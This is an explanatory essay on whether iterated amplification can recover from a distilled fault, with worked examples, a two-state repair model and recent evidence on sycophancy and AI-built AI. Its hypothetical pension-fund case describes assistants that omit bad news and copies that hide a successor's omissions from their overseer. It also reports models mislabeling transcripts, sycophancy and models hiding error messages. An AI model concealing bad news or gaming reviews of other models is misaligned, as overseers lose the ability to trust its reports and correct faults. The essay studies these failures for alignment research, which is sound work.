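# Recoverability from mistakes in iterated amplification: whether one distilled habit can permanently corrupt the system

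## How iterated amplification trains an AI, and where a mistake can enter

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge without help. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their operators intend), developed it in essays from 2016 onwards and, while at OpenAI, in a 2018 paper. Many writers call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. In each round of training, a person works with many copies of the current model, and together they supervise the training of the next model. The person gets better help each round, so the supervision can in principle keep up with the model being trained.

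In iterated amplification, the supervisor of each new model consists partly of copies of the previous model. If an early model picks up a bad habit, the copies that should catch it in the next model may have it too. The system is recoverable if a later round will find and remove such a fault before it causes irreversible harm. Whether it is recoverable depends on the details of the training loop.

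### The loop

Machine learning needs a training signal, which is a measure of how well a model is doing. A program can supply this signal for chess, and a human judge can supply it for driving. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. For these tasks, developers usually use a measurable proxy, and optimising hard for a proxy goes wrong. For example, a system that maximises reported user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

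Their alternative starts with a person H and a weak model A0. H takes a question that is too hard for A0, breaks it into subquestions, hands each one to a separate copy of A0, reads the replies and composes an answer. This step is amplification. The team of H and the copies, Amplify(H, A0), is slower and more expensive than A0 but gives better answers. Distillation then trains a single fast model, A1, to do what the team would do or would approve of. In the next round H works with copies of A1, and that team trains A2. In general:

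A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

The overseer is whoever judges the model in training. At first that is H alone, and later it is H with copies of the previous model.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies do not have to work together efficiently, since even a team of ten that performs 10 percent better than one copy provides a training signal for the next model. Distillation usually loses part of the gain, so A1 ends up stronger than A0 but weaker than the team that trained it. The design relies on this gap between A1 and the team, because the overseer has to be more capable than the model it judges.

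Suppose, as an invented example, that H has only a company's 200-page annual report from which to judge whether the company can repay the loans that fall due next year. A0 can find a figure in the report but cannot judge whether a company is sound. H asks one copy of A0 for the cash balance, another for the cash the business should bring in next year, and a third for the loans that fall due. The copies reply with 40 million, 30 million and 90 million. H adds the first two figures, compares the sum with the loans, and writes that the company will be about 20 million short unless it finds a new lender. H and the copies repeat this for many companies, and training on the results produces A1, which reads a report and answers the repayment question in one step.

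In round two, H takes on a harder question, whether a pension fund should lend to this company for ten years. H asks copies of A1 whether the company can repay next year's loans, whether its profits come from its regular business, and whether any lawsuit threatens it. The reply about the loans is now a single line, "short by about 20 million, new loan likely". H weighs it against the other replies, and A2 learns to give lending advice directly.

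In round one, H saw the three figures and did the sum. In round two, H receives a conclusion and sees the 90 million only if H thinks to ask for it. A1's way of answering the repayment question has become a subroutine, a learned way of handling one kind of subtask that later agents call on or inherit. A1 trains on answers produced by breaking questions into subquestions, but it doesn't have to repeat those steps or do H's sum. As Christiano and colleagues note, the new model may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. For example, A1 might have learned that companies in certain industries nearly always find a new lender.

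### What distillation consists of

Popular accounts often describe distillation as copying. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, describes a "student" model that learns to mimic the outputs of a "teacher", the amplified system. The 2018 experiments also used only imitation, which may be one reason this description has persisted.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, lists as a common misconception the idea that his proposal consists only of repeated imitation. Imitation mainly gives the new model a starting point. Most of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a high score. The score reflects the approval of the amplified overseer, who also questions the model about why it acted as it did and penalises reasoning that looks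 subversive. Thorough inspection takes too much work to do every time, so the overseer audits at random and punishes heavily. The model is also trained for robustness, with red teams constructing situations in which it would have something to gain by working against its overseer.

Under pure imitation, a fault in A1 shows up in the answers of the team that contains A1, and A2 copies it and may add faults of its own. Under training for approval, A2 loses whatever the overseer penalises, so a fault in A1 reaches A2 only if the overseer misses it or sees nothing wrong with it. This answers the objection that errors must accumulate over a hundred rounds, but it relies on the overseer to catch them. According to the FAQ, the human inspects some of the new model's reasoning, and the assistants, which are copies of the previous model, inspect most of it. Christiano hopes to make this step work through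 informed oversight, meaning that the overseer knows everything relevant that the model knows about its own action, and corrigibility, an agent's disposition to keep its overseer informed and in control.

### HCH, the ideal that the rounds approximate

If imitation were perfect and the rounds never stopped, the result would be a system in which H answers each question with the help of copies of H, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano named this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose that H consults two copies of the previous model in every round and that A0 contributes nothing. Then A1 stands for one person, A2 for three, A3 for seven, and A(n) for 2^n − 1, which passes a thousand at the tenth round. Nobody can assemble the endless tree, but imagining it separates the worry that a vast hierarchy of people, each with a small task, would make bad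 decisions from the worry that the trained models won't behave like the people in the tree. For example, if H would overlook a company's hidden debts, HCH will too, and faithful training will reproduce the oversight. But if A1 plays down bad figures that H would have reported, it has departed from HCH.

### AlphaGo Zero and the missing referee

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Christiano compared iterated amplification with AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero learns a function p that predicts, from the board position, which move the program will finally choose, and a function v that predicts who will win. To pick a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using p to decide which moves to explore and v to evaluate the resulting positions. The search finds better moves than p would alone,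 and training adjusts p to predict the outcome of the search. A better p then improves the next search, which gives p a better target. Iterated amplification uses the same loop, with the model A in place of p and H consulting many copies of A in place of the search.

The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is limited because Go has a fixed rule for who won, and iterated amplification has no equivalent. Charlie Steiner, in the discussion under the post, observed that somebody wins a simulated game even when both sides play badly or at random, so the program always gets a signal from outside its own predictions. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that the human eventually answers some questions with no model to consult, which ties iterated amplification to reality too. Steiner accepted this for the data from real human work, but not for the simulated part of the process. Christiano agreed that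 AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its summary of the research, saying that the AlphaGo Zero method reinforces a training signal that already exists, whereas iterated amplification has to build one up.

This difference greatly affects whether training corrects a fault. If p undervalues a certain attack, the program loses games to that attack, and training on those losses corrects p. If A1 underestimates the risk that a borrower finds no new lender, the bad loan may take ten years to fail, and until then only the overseer can catch the error in the training loop.

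### The experiments of 2018

Concern about stability partly motivated the 2018 paper. Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five toy problems in which they could check every answer. In one, they gave the model a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items and asked where a given item would be after k repetitions. A question about 2k shuffles decomposes into two questions about k shuffles, first where the item is after k, and then where an item in that place would be after k more. The other problems included finding the shortest path through a network and the value of a variable from a long chain of assignments.

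A hand-coded algorithm took the place of the human. It answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per problem, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification solved the problems with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training, and used about twice as much computation per question.

These runs include a small case of recovery. The model began by answering at random, so the first teams worked with useless help, yet the errors did not persist. This was probably because the stand-in for H could ask certain primitive questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, and receive the true answer without going through the model. Correct answers to simple questions made slightly harder questions answerable, and accuracy spread from there to harder ones. This is weak evidence about recoverability, because random errors do not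 agree with one another and the true answers to primitive questions were always available. The experiments did not introduce a systematic habit that primitive questions would fail to expose. The paper claims little beyond its toy problems, and says that the results give no evidence about whether people can break down interesting tasks in the real world.

### Three ways in for a mistake

A mistake can enter through the human's judgement, through the combination of copies, or through the training of the new model.

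If H never asks whether the company has guaranteed another firm's debts, no copy looks for guarantees, and A1 learns to judge financial health without them. Nothing outside the loop would reveal the gap, because the only standard for a good answer is how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies. Running the scheme at scale adds another source of error. To reduce human labour, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and what H would conclude, then used this model instead of H to produce the main model's training data. The main model therefore also trains on any errors the second model makes in predicting H.

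Combining copies can go wrong even when each copy does its own job properly. In the FAQ's example, an operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal, and another group pursues it by counting every view three times. Rare mistakes also add up. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of its decisions, and a task requires all ten decisions to be right, the task fails in 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent, of cases, assuming the mistakes are independent. CeSIA uses this figure to show how a more capable team can be less reliable. The 2018 measurements show a weak form of this effect. A team working on questions at one level of difficulty was slightly less accurate than the model was one level down, because each right answer depended on several others.

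Training the new model can also introduce a mistake. A1 learns from a finite set of examples and scores, and many habits would fit them. Suppose the overseer gave slightly higher marks to summaries that read smoothly, and summaries read more smoothly without the awkward paragraph about next year's loans. A1 may learn to drop the paragraph, although H never wanted that and no copy of A0 did it. In the discussion of paulfchristiano's post, a commenter named Ofer called safe distillation probably the hardest challenge of the approach.

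How long a fault lasts depends on its source. A misunderstanding between copies may disappear when H divides the next task differently. H's own omission recurs in every round, but colleagues can question H, and H can learn about guarantees from a book. A habit that distillation has put into A1 is present in every copy that H consults in round two, including the copies that inspect A2.

### How far models now build their successors

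AI companies have begun to use existing models throughout the development of new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a rating of AI involvement in its own research and development, on a scale from none to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of that work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work, but does not operate fully autonomously in any measured area.

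Anthropic drew these figures about itself from internal work records, including Slack, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. In November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, provided a partial outside check. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. METR's main finding, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and METR's estimate that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from using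 AI in research. METR also found that staff use the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

That is a general difficulty. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show whether human oversight can keep pace.

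Strictly speaking, a practice is iterated amplification only if a human working with copies of the current model supplies the training signal for the next model, which then becomes the human's helper. Claude's work on research and code does not qualify, because the older model shapes its successor through the programs, data and tests it helps write, while the successor's training signal can come from elsewhere. Training a model on an older model's answers is distillation without amplification. Having an existing model score a new model's answers, and training the new model on those scores, is closer to iterated amplification. It meets the definition if a human uses copies of the existing model to decide the scores, then uses the new model for the same job in the next round.

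Anthropic's monitoring of its agents partly resembles an amplified overseer. About 30,000 agents work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Raj, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a human. This lets people oversee far more activity than they could read, but they have to rely on the filter. The published descriptions present the system as a safeguard on agents at work and don't mention using its verdicts as a training signal.

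A fault can also pass through the looser routes. If a model writes the tests for its successor and leaves out a kind of case it handles badly, the successor can pass every test and still have the same weakness.

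## The assistant that hides bad news, and what recovery would mean

The case for permanent corruption is strongest for a fault like withholding bad news, which leaves reports that look complete. Bad arithmetic is easier to catch because anyone can check the totals. If a model also withholds bad news about the models themselves, the people who train the next generation may never learn that they have something to fix.

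### Three rounds of training

Suppose H now supervises the loans a pension fund has already made, and is training an assistant to report on them. In round one, copies of A0 help by looking up figures. H rates each answer from 1 to 5, the example scale in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. One week H asks how the ten largest loans are doing. Nine borrowers have paid on time. The tenth, a shipping company, has missed two payments, and the fund will probably lose 60 million.

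The model in training might open with the shipping company and the likely loss, or it might write that nine of the ten largest loans are on schedule and say nothing more about the tenth. Every statement in the smoother answer is true. H sees only one answer to each question, so H can't tell from a smooth answer how much it has left out. H doesn't mean to punish candour, but bad news is unpleasant to read, and over some thousands of questions the frank answers score 3.6 on average and the smooth ones 4.1. A1 therefore learns to soften distressing news, and to omit it where softening is not enough. This requires only a tendency to drop a certain kind of sentence, not a plan to deceive anyone.

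H had the best chance to notice the habit in round one, because A0 did not have it. H could have asked a copy of A0 for a list of missed payments and compared it with the answer.

In round two, copies of A1 help H train A2. H shows A2's latest report to a copy of A1 and asks whether it leaves out anything important. The copy can see from the payment records that A2 left out a loss of 60 million, but that is distressing news, so the copy replies that the report covers the main points. H gives A2 a 5. The score reflects neither the loss nor A2's failure to report it, so H has no reason to change how the training works. Anthropic has seen models do something similar in simulations, where they mislabeled transcripts to shape what happened downstream.

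In round three, H asks copies of A2 to review the whole project, including whether the assistants report problems fully. The true answer would be the worst news H could get, so the copies hide it and report that standards are high. After several rounds without a complaint, H spends less time on checks and gives the assistants more to do. The overseer now can't see either the bad loans or the habit that conceals them.

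*Paul's research agenda FAQ* considers a similar worry about delegation. A person asks a well-meaning assistant to make sure things are going as planned, the assistant passes the job to another, and a hundred layers down the last assistant has a badly distorted idea of what the person cares about. Christiano proposes training every model to ask its overseer whenever it is uncertain what the overseer would approve of. This helps when a model is uncertain, but A1 is unlikely to be, because its thousands of ratings all point the same way.

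The habit is also hard to classify. The discussion under Wei Dai's 2018 post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* includes the case of an AI that is asked to make money and breaks into a bank without leaving a trace, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano counted this as a mistake. He would have considered it a worse failure if the AI had left no trace in order to escape correction, or had cut back the usual ways of keeping people informed. He thought developers could plausibly prevent these worse failures because an AI has to do something to commit them. A1's habit also cuts back what H learns, but A1 only has to leave sentences out.

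### Five premises for a permanent blind spot

The blind spot becomes permanent only if five premises hold:

1. Training rewards the habit, or at least fails to penalise it.
2. Distillation passes the habit on to the next model.
3. The habit removes the evidence that would expose it.
4. There is no outside channel, that is, no source of evidence about the system that bypasses every model that might carry the fault.
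5. Greater capability does not undo the habit.

All five have to hold in every later round. If one fails, somebody gets a chance to repair the system, although they may not use it.

Training can recreate the habit even when distillation does not pass it on. Suppose the developers grow suspicious of A1, discard it, and train a replacement from scratch with H as the only judge. The replacement inherits nothing from A1, but H still dislikes bad news and rates it lower, so the replacement also learns to hide it. Discarding A1 only helps if the developers also change how H rates answers, and they will not think to do that unless they know what the fault was.

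The story's most demanding assumption is that the habit removes evidence of itself. A1 learned from ratings of news about loans, yet in round two it treated "A2 has left something out" as the same kind of bad news as "the borrower has defaulted", which a real model might not do. If A1 has learned only to play down financial losses, its copies will report A2's omissions freely, and H will find out in the first round after the habit appears. Whether the habit becomes permanent therefore depends on how widely it generalises, which needs to be tested by experiment.

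H can also influence this directly by rewarding copies that report omissions. An overseer who dislikes hearing about losses may still be pleased to hear about faults in a model, because finding them is the point of the review. If H gives a 5 to every copy that correctly reports an omission, training penalises silence about other models even while it rewards silence about loans. The fund may go on losing money for a while, but the copies in round two will tell H why. To know which reported omissions are real, though, H needs the payment records or someone who has read them.

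### Four variants

**Tact.** Suppose that A1 mentions the shipping company gently, in the last paragraph, and answers every direct question in full. Training rewards this habit, and distillation passes it on, perhaps forever. But it doesn't create a permanent blind spot, because H can still get the evidence. If H asks for the largest expected loss, A1 gives it, and if H asks a copy of A1 to look for omissions, the copy lists them.

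Tact is safe only as long as H knows what to ask. H will ask about missed payments, because lenders always do, but may not ask whether a borrower has just lost its insurance. A general question, such as "what would I most dislike learning about these loans?", covers more possibilities. It also lets the developers tell tact from concealment, because they can ask it about cases where they already know the answer. A tactful model will give the bad news when asked this, so a model that still leaves it out has the harmful habit.

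**A summariser that drops rare risks.** This model condenses a 200-page report into one page and leaves out anything with less than a 1 in 50 chance of happening, to save space rather than to spare H's feelings. Training rarely penalises the omission. For example, if each of twenty loans has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, there is an 82 percent chance that none fails, and the summaries look excellent. Copies of the model drop the same risks when they check one another's summaries, so H never sees them.

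The summariser, however, hides only rare risks. Its habit of omitting them affects every page it writes, so the habit is not itself a rare risk. If H asks a copy whether the summaries leave out unlikely events, the copy has no learned reason to say no. The assistant that hides bad news also hides its own habit, because discovery of the habit would be bad news. The summariser may still do more damage in the short run, since a rare event can ruin the fund.

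**The overseer reads raw records.** Suppose A1 has the harmful habit in full, but each week H picks 20 loans at random and compares the assistant's reports with the payment history in the bank's own ledger. If the fund has 1,000 loans and the assistant is hiding missed payments on ten of them, H has about an 18 percent chance of catching at least one in the first week and about 87 percent within ten weeks. The blind spot won't last, even if the other four premises all hold.

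The ledger counts as an outside channel only if H chooses the loans, because a copy of A1 that chose them might pass over the bad ones. No model that might have the habit must be allowed to keep or tidy the ledger. H must also be able to understand it, which becomes harder as the work grows. A person who can read a payment history could not read a year of messages among thousands of agents.

Splitting the records among many readers helps less than one might expect. Christiano proposed showing each human only small pieces of a task, partly because a short, simple message is less likely to mislead or manipulate its reader. Wei Dai's main objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* is that people can apply much of their knowledge only when they see the whole task. A good translator who sees one phrase at a time cannot use everything they know about the language. Fifty people who each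 read one page of a loan file will find nothing wrong, though an experienced lender who reads the whole file may sense that a letter is missing.

Suppose A1 sometimes loses a carried digit when it adds long columns, so some totals come out exactly 100,000 short. H doesn't notice, and A2 picks up the fault. A copy of A1 that re-adds the column may well make the same mistake, so rechecking doesn't help much. But the fault doesn't stop the copies from reporting problems they find. When a total disagrees with the closing balance on a bank statement, a copy will mention it, and a more capable copy is more likely to trace the cause.

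A commenter under *Another take on agent foundations* expected an AI that had changed itself for the worse to be competent enough to notice and undo the change, provided that the change only degraded its performance. The commenter did not expect this of changes that drastically altered the AI's behaviour. The arithmetic fault degrades performance on any measure, but hiding bad news raises H's rating, the measure that training uses.

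Greater capability could weaken or strengthen the assistant's habit of hiding bad news. A more capable assistant better understands what people want, and probably represents internally that H would rather know about a loss of 60 million. But it can also better predict which sentences will upset H and avoid writing them. Since training rewards what H approves of at the time, a better understanding of H may simply make the assistant better at hiding bad news.

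### What recoverability means

To recover from a fault, a training scheme has to detect and remove it in time. A score that falls whenever the fault appears is enough to detect it, even without a diagnosis.

Let R be the number of rounds between the arrival of a fault and its removal, and let D be the number of rounds until the fault first does irreversible harm. The scheme recovers from that fault with probability P(R < D), and a guarantee of recovery would require this probability to be 1. The probability depends on both the fault and the scheme. The same training loop may nearly always recover from bad arithmetic but hardly ever from concealment, so calling a scheme "recoverable" means little without naming the faults.

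Self-repair is the most demanding kind of recoverability. A later model, or the team that trains it, removes the fault in the normal course of training, without outside help. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai asked how iterated amplification would do this after an error by H. Ordinary neural network training uses gradient descent, which calculates how much each of the network's internal settings contributed to an error and adjusts them all slightly. Wei Dai could see no equivalent for a team whose answer comes from a large tree of subquestions.

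Another participant suggested one, using the example of an amplified overseer in a room with a vase. The overseer does not know that vases break. It looks up "vase" in a shared store of background knowledge, finds nothing, handles the vase roughly and breaks it. After somebody gives the overseer negative feedback, a separate process works back through the decision, identifies the missing fact that would have changed it, and adds to the store that vases are breakable. The next time, the same lookup returns that fact and the overseer takes more care.

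Wei Dai doubted that the tracing would work on a large task. In his example, a system translating an ambiguous sentence picks the wrong meaning after two big branches of the tree have estimated how likely each meaning is. The system learns that the translation was wrong, but the mistake could lie almost anywhere in either branch. A programmer debugging ordinary translation software can check whether each intermediate result makes sense. This is harder with the tree because it has exponentially many parts, the people who produce them see only fragments, and distillation then compresses the whole into a network. The other participant replied that one could design the tree to be easier to trace, just as one can write a program to be easier to debug.

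Either way, the repair begins when somebody sees a broken vase or a bad translation. In the pension fund example, the report on the shipping company gets a 5, so nobody sees a mistake, and even a tracing procedure that works perfectly would have nothing to trace.

Outside repair depends on people who are not part of the loop and who have evidence that something is wrong, the authority to stop the training, and something sound to go back to. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that a programmer whose AI assistant makes a mess of a web app can restore an earlier version of the code, so even bad mistakes do limited damage. A founder who hires the wrong chief executive can't restore the company that way. If the fund's developers kept A0 and its training data, and they discover the habit at round twenty, they can go back to A0 and lose nineteen rounds of work. They can do this without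 knowing how the habit arose, but H's ratings will then produce it again.

Both self-repair and outside repair have to happen in time. Retraining A2 does not bring back the 60 million that the fund could have saved by acting when the shipping company first missed a payment. The harm would be more serious if H, relying on the assistants' favourable reports, had irreversibly decided to let them approve loans without H's signature. Christiano argued in the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that an AI can recognise many dangerous decisions without being able to judge them well. For example, an AI needs little sophistication to see that a binding agreement about all its future behaviour is a big deal, even if it needs a great deal to tell whether the agreement is a good one. An assistant that stopped for approval before every irreversible step would give a slow repair more time,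 but its overseer would still be deciding on the information that the assistant supplied.

### Reliability and alignment are different properties

Reliability is how often faults occur, while recoverability depends on what happens afterwards. The models in the 2018 experiments were extremely unreliable at first, because they began by answering at random, yet they recovered. A scheme that picked up one fault in a million rounds and kept it permanently would be extremely reliable but unable to recover.

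When Wei Dai pressed Christiano on error correction, Christiano replied that he did not expect to use anything like the tracing procedure. If something went wrong, he would add the case to a store of experience and trust the mechanism that makes decisions from that store. He said the aim was to make fewer errors than an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, rather than to make errors and then correct them in the same way. This aim is reasonable for a method that has to compete with ordinary training, but it leaves open what happens to the errors that get through. The store can only help with failures that are added to it.

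Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do", even if it makes mistakes, including catastrophic ones. An assistant could sincerely try to help H, wrongly believe that H is better off without distressing news, and leave it out for as long as anyone trains its successors. Such an assistant might count as aligned under this definition, but the fund would not recover. A model that is working against its users, by contrast, may be easy to recover from if they can see what it is doing and can switch it off.

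The gap is wider for a team. Christiano acknowledged in the same discussion that a giant organisation made of aligned agents can be unaligned, so good intentions in every copy would not determine what the whole system does. Another participant defined alignment more broadly, so that developers who get it right can make a moral error without automatically causing a catastrophe. Under that definition, alignment already includes some recoverability.

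### Self-stabilisation

Computer science has an established notion of a system that repairs itself. In 1974 Edsger Dijkstra called a system self-stabilising if it reaches a correct state in a finite number of steps from any starting state, and then stays correct until something disturbs it.

One of his examples is a ring of machines in which exactly one machine at a time should have permission to act. Each machine holds a number and can read only that number and its left-hand neighbour's. An ordinary machine has permission when the two numbers differ, and it acts by copying its neighbour's number. One special machine instead has permission when the two numbers are the same, and it acts by adding one to its own number, going back to zero after the largest number allowed.

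For example, four machines stand in a ring, each holding a number from 0 to 4. The first is the special one, and its left-hand neighbour is the fourth. A power failure scrambles the numbers to 2, 0, 3, 1. The three ordinary machines now all differ from their left-hand neighbours, so all three have permission at once, which is an error. If they act in order, the second machine copies the 2, then the third and fourth do the same, and the ring holds 2, 2, 2, 2. Now only the special machine has permission. It moves on to 3, which gives permission to the second machine alone, and from then on permission travels round the ring correctly. The ring may take longer to recover if the machines act in another order, but it always does, and no machine has to detect that the ring as a whole is in a bad state.

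Iterated amplification lacks two things that make this work. In Dijkstra's ring, an error can scramble the numbers but cannot change the rules, so every machine still follows the right rule after the power failure. In iterated amplification, the fault is in the model that also does the checking, so A1's habit changes how copies of A1 review A2. The equivalent in the ring would be a power failure that made the machines stop copying their neighbours and report that all the numbers matched.

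The ring also needs a machine that follows a different rule from the rest. If all four machines followed the same rule and opposite machines started in matching states, opposite machines could keep making the same moves in turn forever, and the ring might never settle on a single permission. In iterated amplification, H is the part of the team that does not behave like a copy. But H acts on what the copies report, so H breaks the symmetry only to the extent that H has evidence other than those reports.

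Self-stabilisation is too strong a requirement for a training scheme in one way and too weak in another. A scheme doesn't need to recover from every conceivable state, since most will never arise. But a self-stabilising ring may pass through any number of bad states before it reaches a good one, which does no harm when the machines can wait, and the pension fund may not be able to.

### A model with two states

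A small calculation shows how much depends on the rate of repair. Suppose that the system is either sound or faulty in any given round. If it is sound, a fault enters in the next round with probability p. If it is faulty, a repair takes place in the next round with probability q. In the long run, the share of rounds in which the fault is present is

p / (p + q)

because entries and repairs must then balance. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured p or q for a real training scheme.

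If a fault enters in 1 percent of rounds, and the developers repair it in 20 percent of the rounds in which it is present, the system is sound for an average of 100 rounds and then faulty for an average of 5. The fault is therefore present in 5 of every 105 rounds, or about 4.8 percent of the time.

Without any repair, a fault stays once it has entered. The probability that it has entered within 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, and this rises towards certainty with more rounds. Many discussions of accumulating errors implicitly rely on a calculation like this, which assumes that q is zero.

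If the fault interferes with its own repair, as the habit of hiding bad news does, and this cuts q from 20 percent to 0.1 percent, the fault lasts 1,000 rounds on average. In the long run, it is present for 1,000 of every 1,100 rounds, or about 91 percent of the time. In a system that starts sound, the probability that the fault is present after 100 rounds is about 61 percent, compared with 63 percent without any repair, so such slow repair makes almost no difference to a project that runs for 100 rounds.

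Prevention can make up for this only if it improves greatly, because the long-run share depends on the ratio of p to q. If the developers cut p tenfold, so the fault enters in 0.1 percent of rounds, and q stays at 0.1 percent, the fault is still present half the time. To get back to 4.8 percent, they would have to cut p to 1 in 20,000. Even then, a fault that got in would last 1,000 rounds on average.

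The same calculation can include irreversible harm. Suppose each round begins with a chance q of repair, and a fault that survives has a 1 percent chance of doing irreversible harm before the next round. The measure of recoverability, P(R < D), is the probability that repair comes before harm, which here equals q / (q + 0.01(1 − q)). This is about 96 percent when q is 20 percent and about 9 percent when q is 0.1 percent, although the fault is equally harmful in both cases.

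Real systems acquire several kinds of fault, which can mislead developers who judge their repairs by experience. Suppose that a fault enters in 1 percent of rounds as before, that the system has at most one fault at a time, and that one fault in ten hides itself. Each round, repair has a 20 percent chance of removing an ordinary fault and a 0.1 percent chance of removing a hidden one. In the long run the system is faulty about half the time, and the fault is hidden in about 96 percent of those faulty rounds. Yet in the early years almost every fault the developers know about will be an ordinary one, fixed in about five rounds. The repair rate will look high in their records because the records include only the faults that somebody found.

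As long as q stays above some fixed positive number, a repair will eventually come with probability 1, so even a fault that lasts 1,000 rounds on average is not strictly permanent. A fault has a real chance of lasting forever only if q is zero or falls fast enough from round to round. Suppose q is 20 percent in the first round and halves in every round after that, because each generation hides bad news a little better and H checks a little less. Then q never reaches zero, but about 65 percent of such faults are never repaired. H's weekly reading of 20 ledger entries could prevent this if its chance of exposing the habit does not shrink as the assistants become more capable.

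## Whether training creates such habits, passes them on and removes them

The pension fund story assumes that training rewards an assistant for hiding bad news, and that distillation passes the habit to the next model. Later training could still remove the habit. Experiments on language models provide evidence about all three steps, although most of them study sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with whatever they believe. Sycophancy is easier to measure than omission, because a researcher can write questions in which the user is plainly wrong and count how often the model agrees.

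### Approval and flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

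OpenAI rewarded flattery unintentionally, just as H unintentionally punishes candour. OpenAI's checks before release also had a weakness that H's checks share. Automated tests and a small user trial gave good results, but the trial measured whether users liked the model, so it had the same bias as the signal that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the trial users had responded well.

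By Sunday 27 April, staff had seen the problem in early usage and user feedback. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI recovered within a week because it had evidence from outside the training process and a sound version to go back to. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many people can recognise flattery. H, by contrast, would find nothing to complain about in a report on nine healthy loans.

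OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and it gave no measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents more systematic evidence that points to a different cause. The researchers ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models with published training recipes, testing the version saved after each major training stage. A model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then imitates good answers (instruction tuning), and then trains on people's preferences. The models were typically sycophantic before the preference stage began. The researchers conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause, and that prevention should begin with the data for the earlier stages.

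The two accounts are compatible. A model can enter preference training with a tendency to please, and a badly chosen signal can then strengthen it. But if the newer finding holds generally, the fund story makes H's task too easy by assuming that A0 was free of the habit. If A0 learned from ordinary business writing to soften bad news, H has no clean copy to compare with, and going back to A0 would not remove the habit. Three models are a small sample, though, and the benchmarks do not measure whether a model omits bad news.

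Approval may also become a less reliable signal over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people prefer fluent, agreeable and confident answers even when these make them less sceptical. Less sceptical people then give less careful ratings, and training on those ratings rewards whatever made the raters less sceptical. No experiment has followed this whole loop, but something similar happens when H spends less time on checks after several rounds without a complaint. The proposed remedy is to compare approval ratings with an independent measure of the quality of the raters' oversight.

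### When a well-meaning assistant would leave something out

An assistant might hide things from H even if H's ratings were perfect. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever reduce what the person can see. In their mathematical model, the person and the assistant earn the same reward, only the person knows exactly how much each outcome is worth, and each may see only part of the situation. The assistant counts as interfering with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person more information.

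In many situations, the best assistant reveals bad news. In one example, an assistant tries to install software, and the installation works half the time. The assistant can first switch on a log that reports failures. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it did not. Without the log, running the experiment earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and earns 0. With the log, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and earns 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares the person's goal therefore switches on the log. Training on human feedback can instead encourage an assistant to hide failures. Emmons and colleagues cite an earlier result by Lang and colleagues that a model can get better feedback by hiding error messages.

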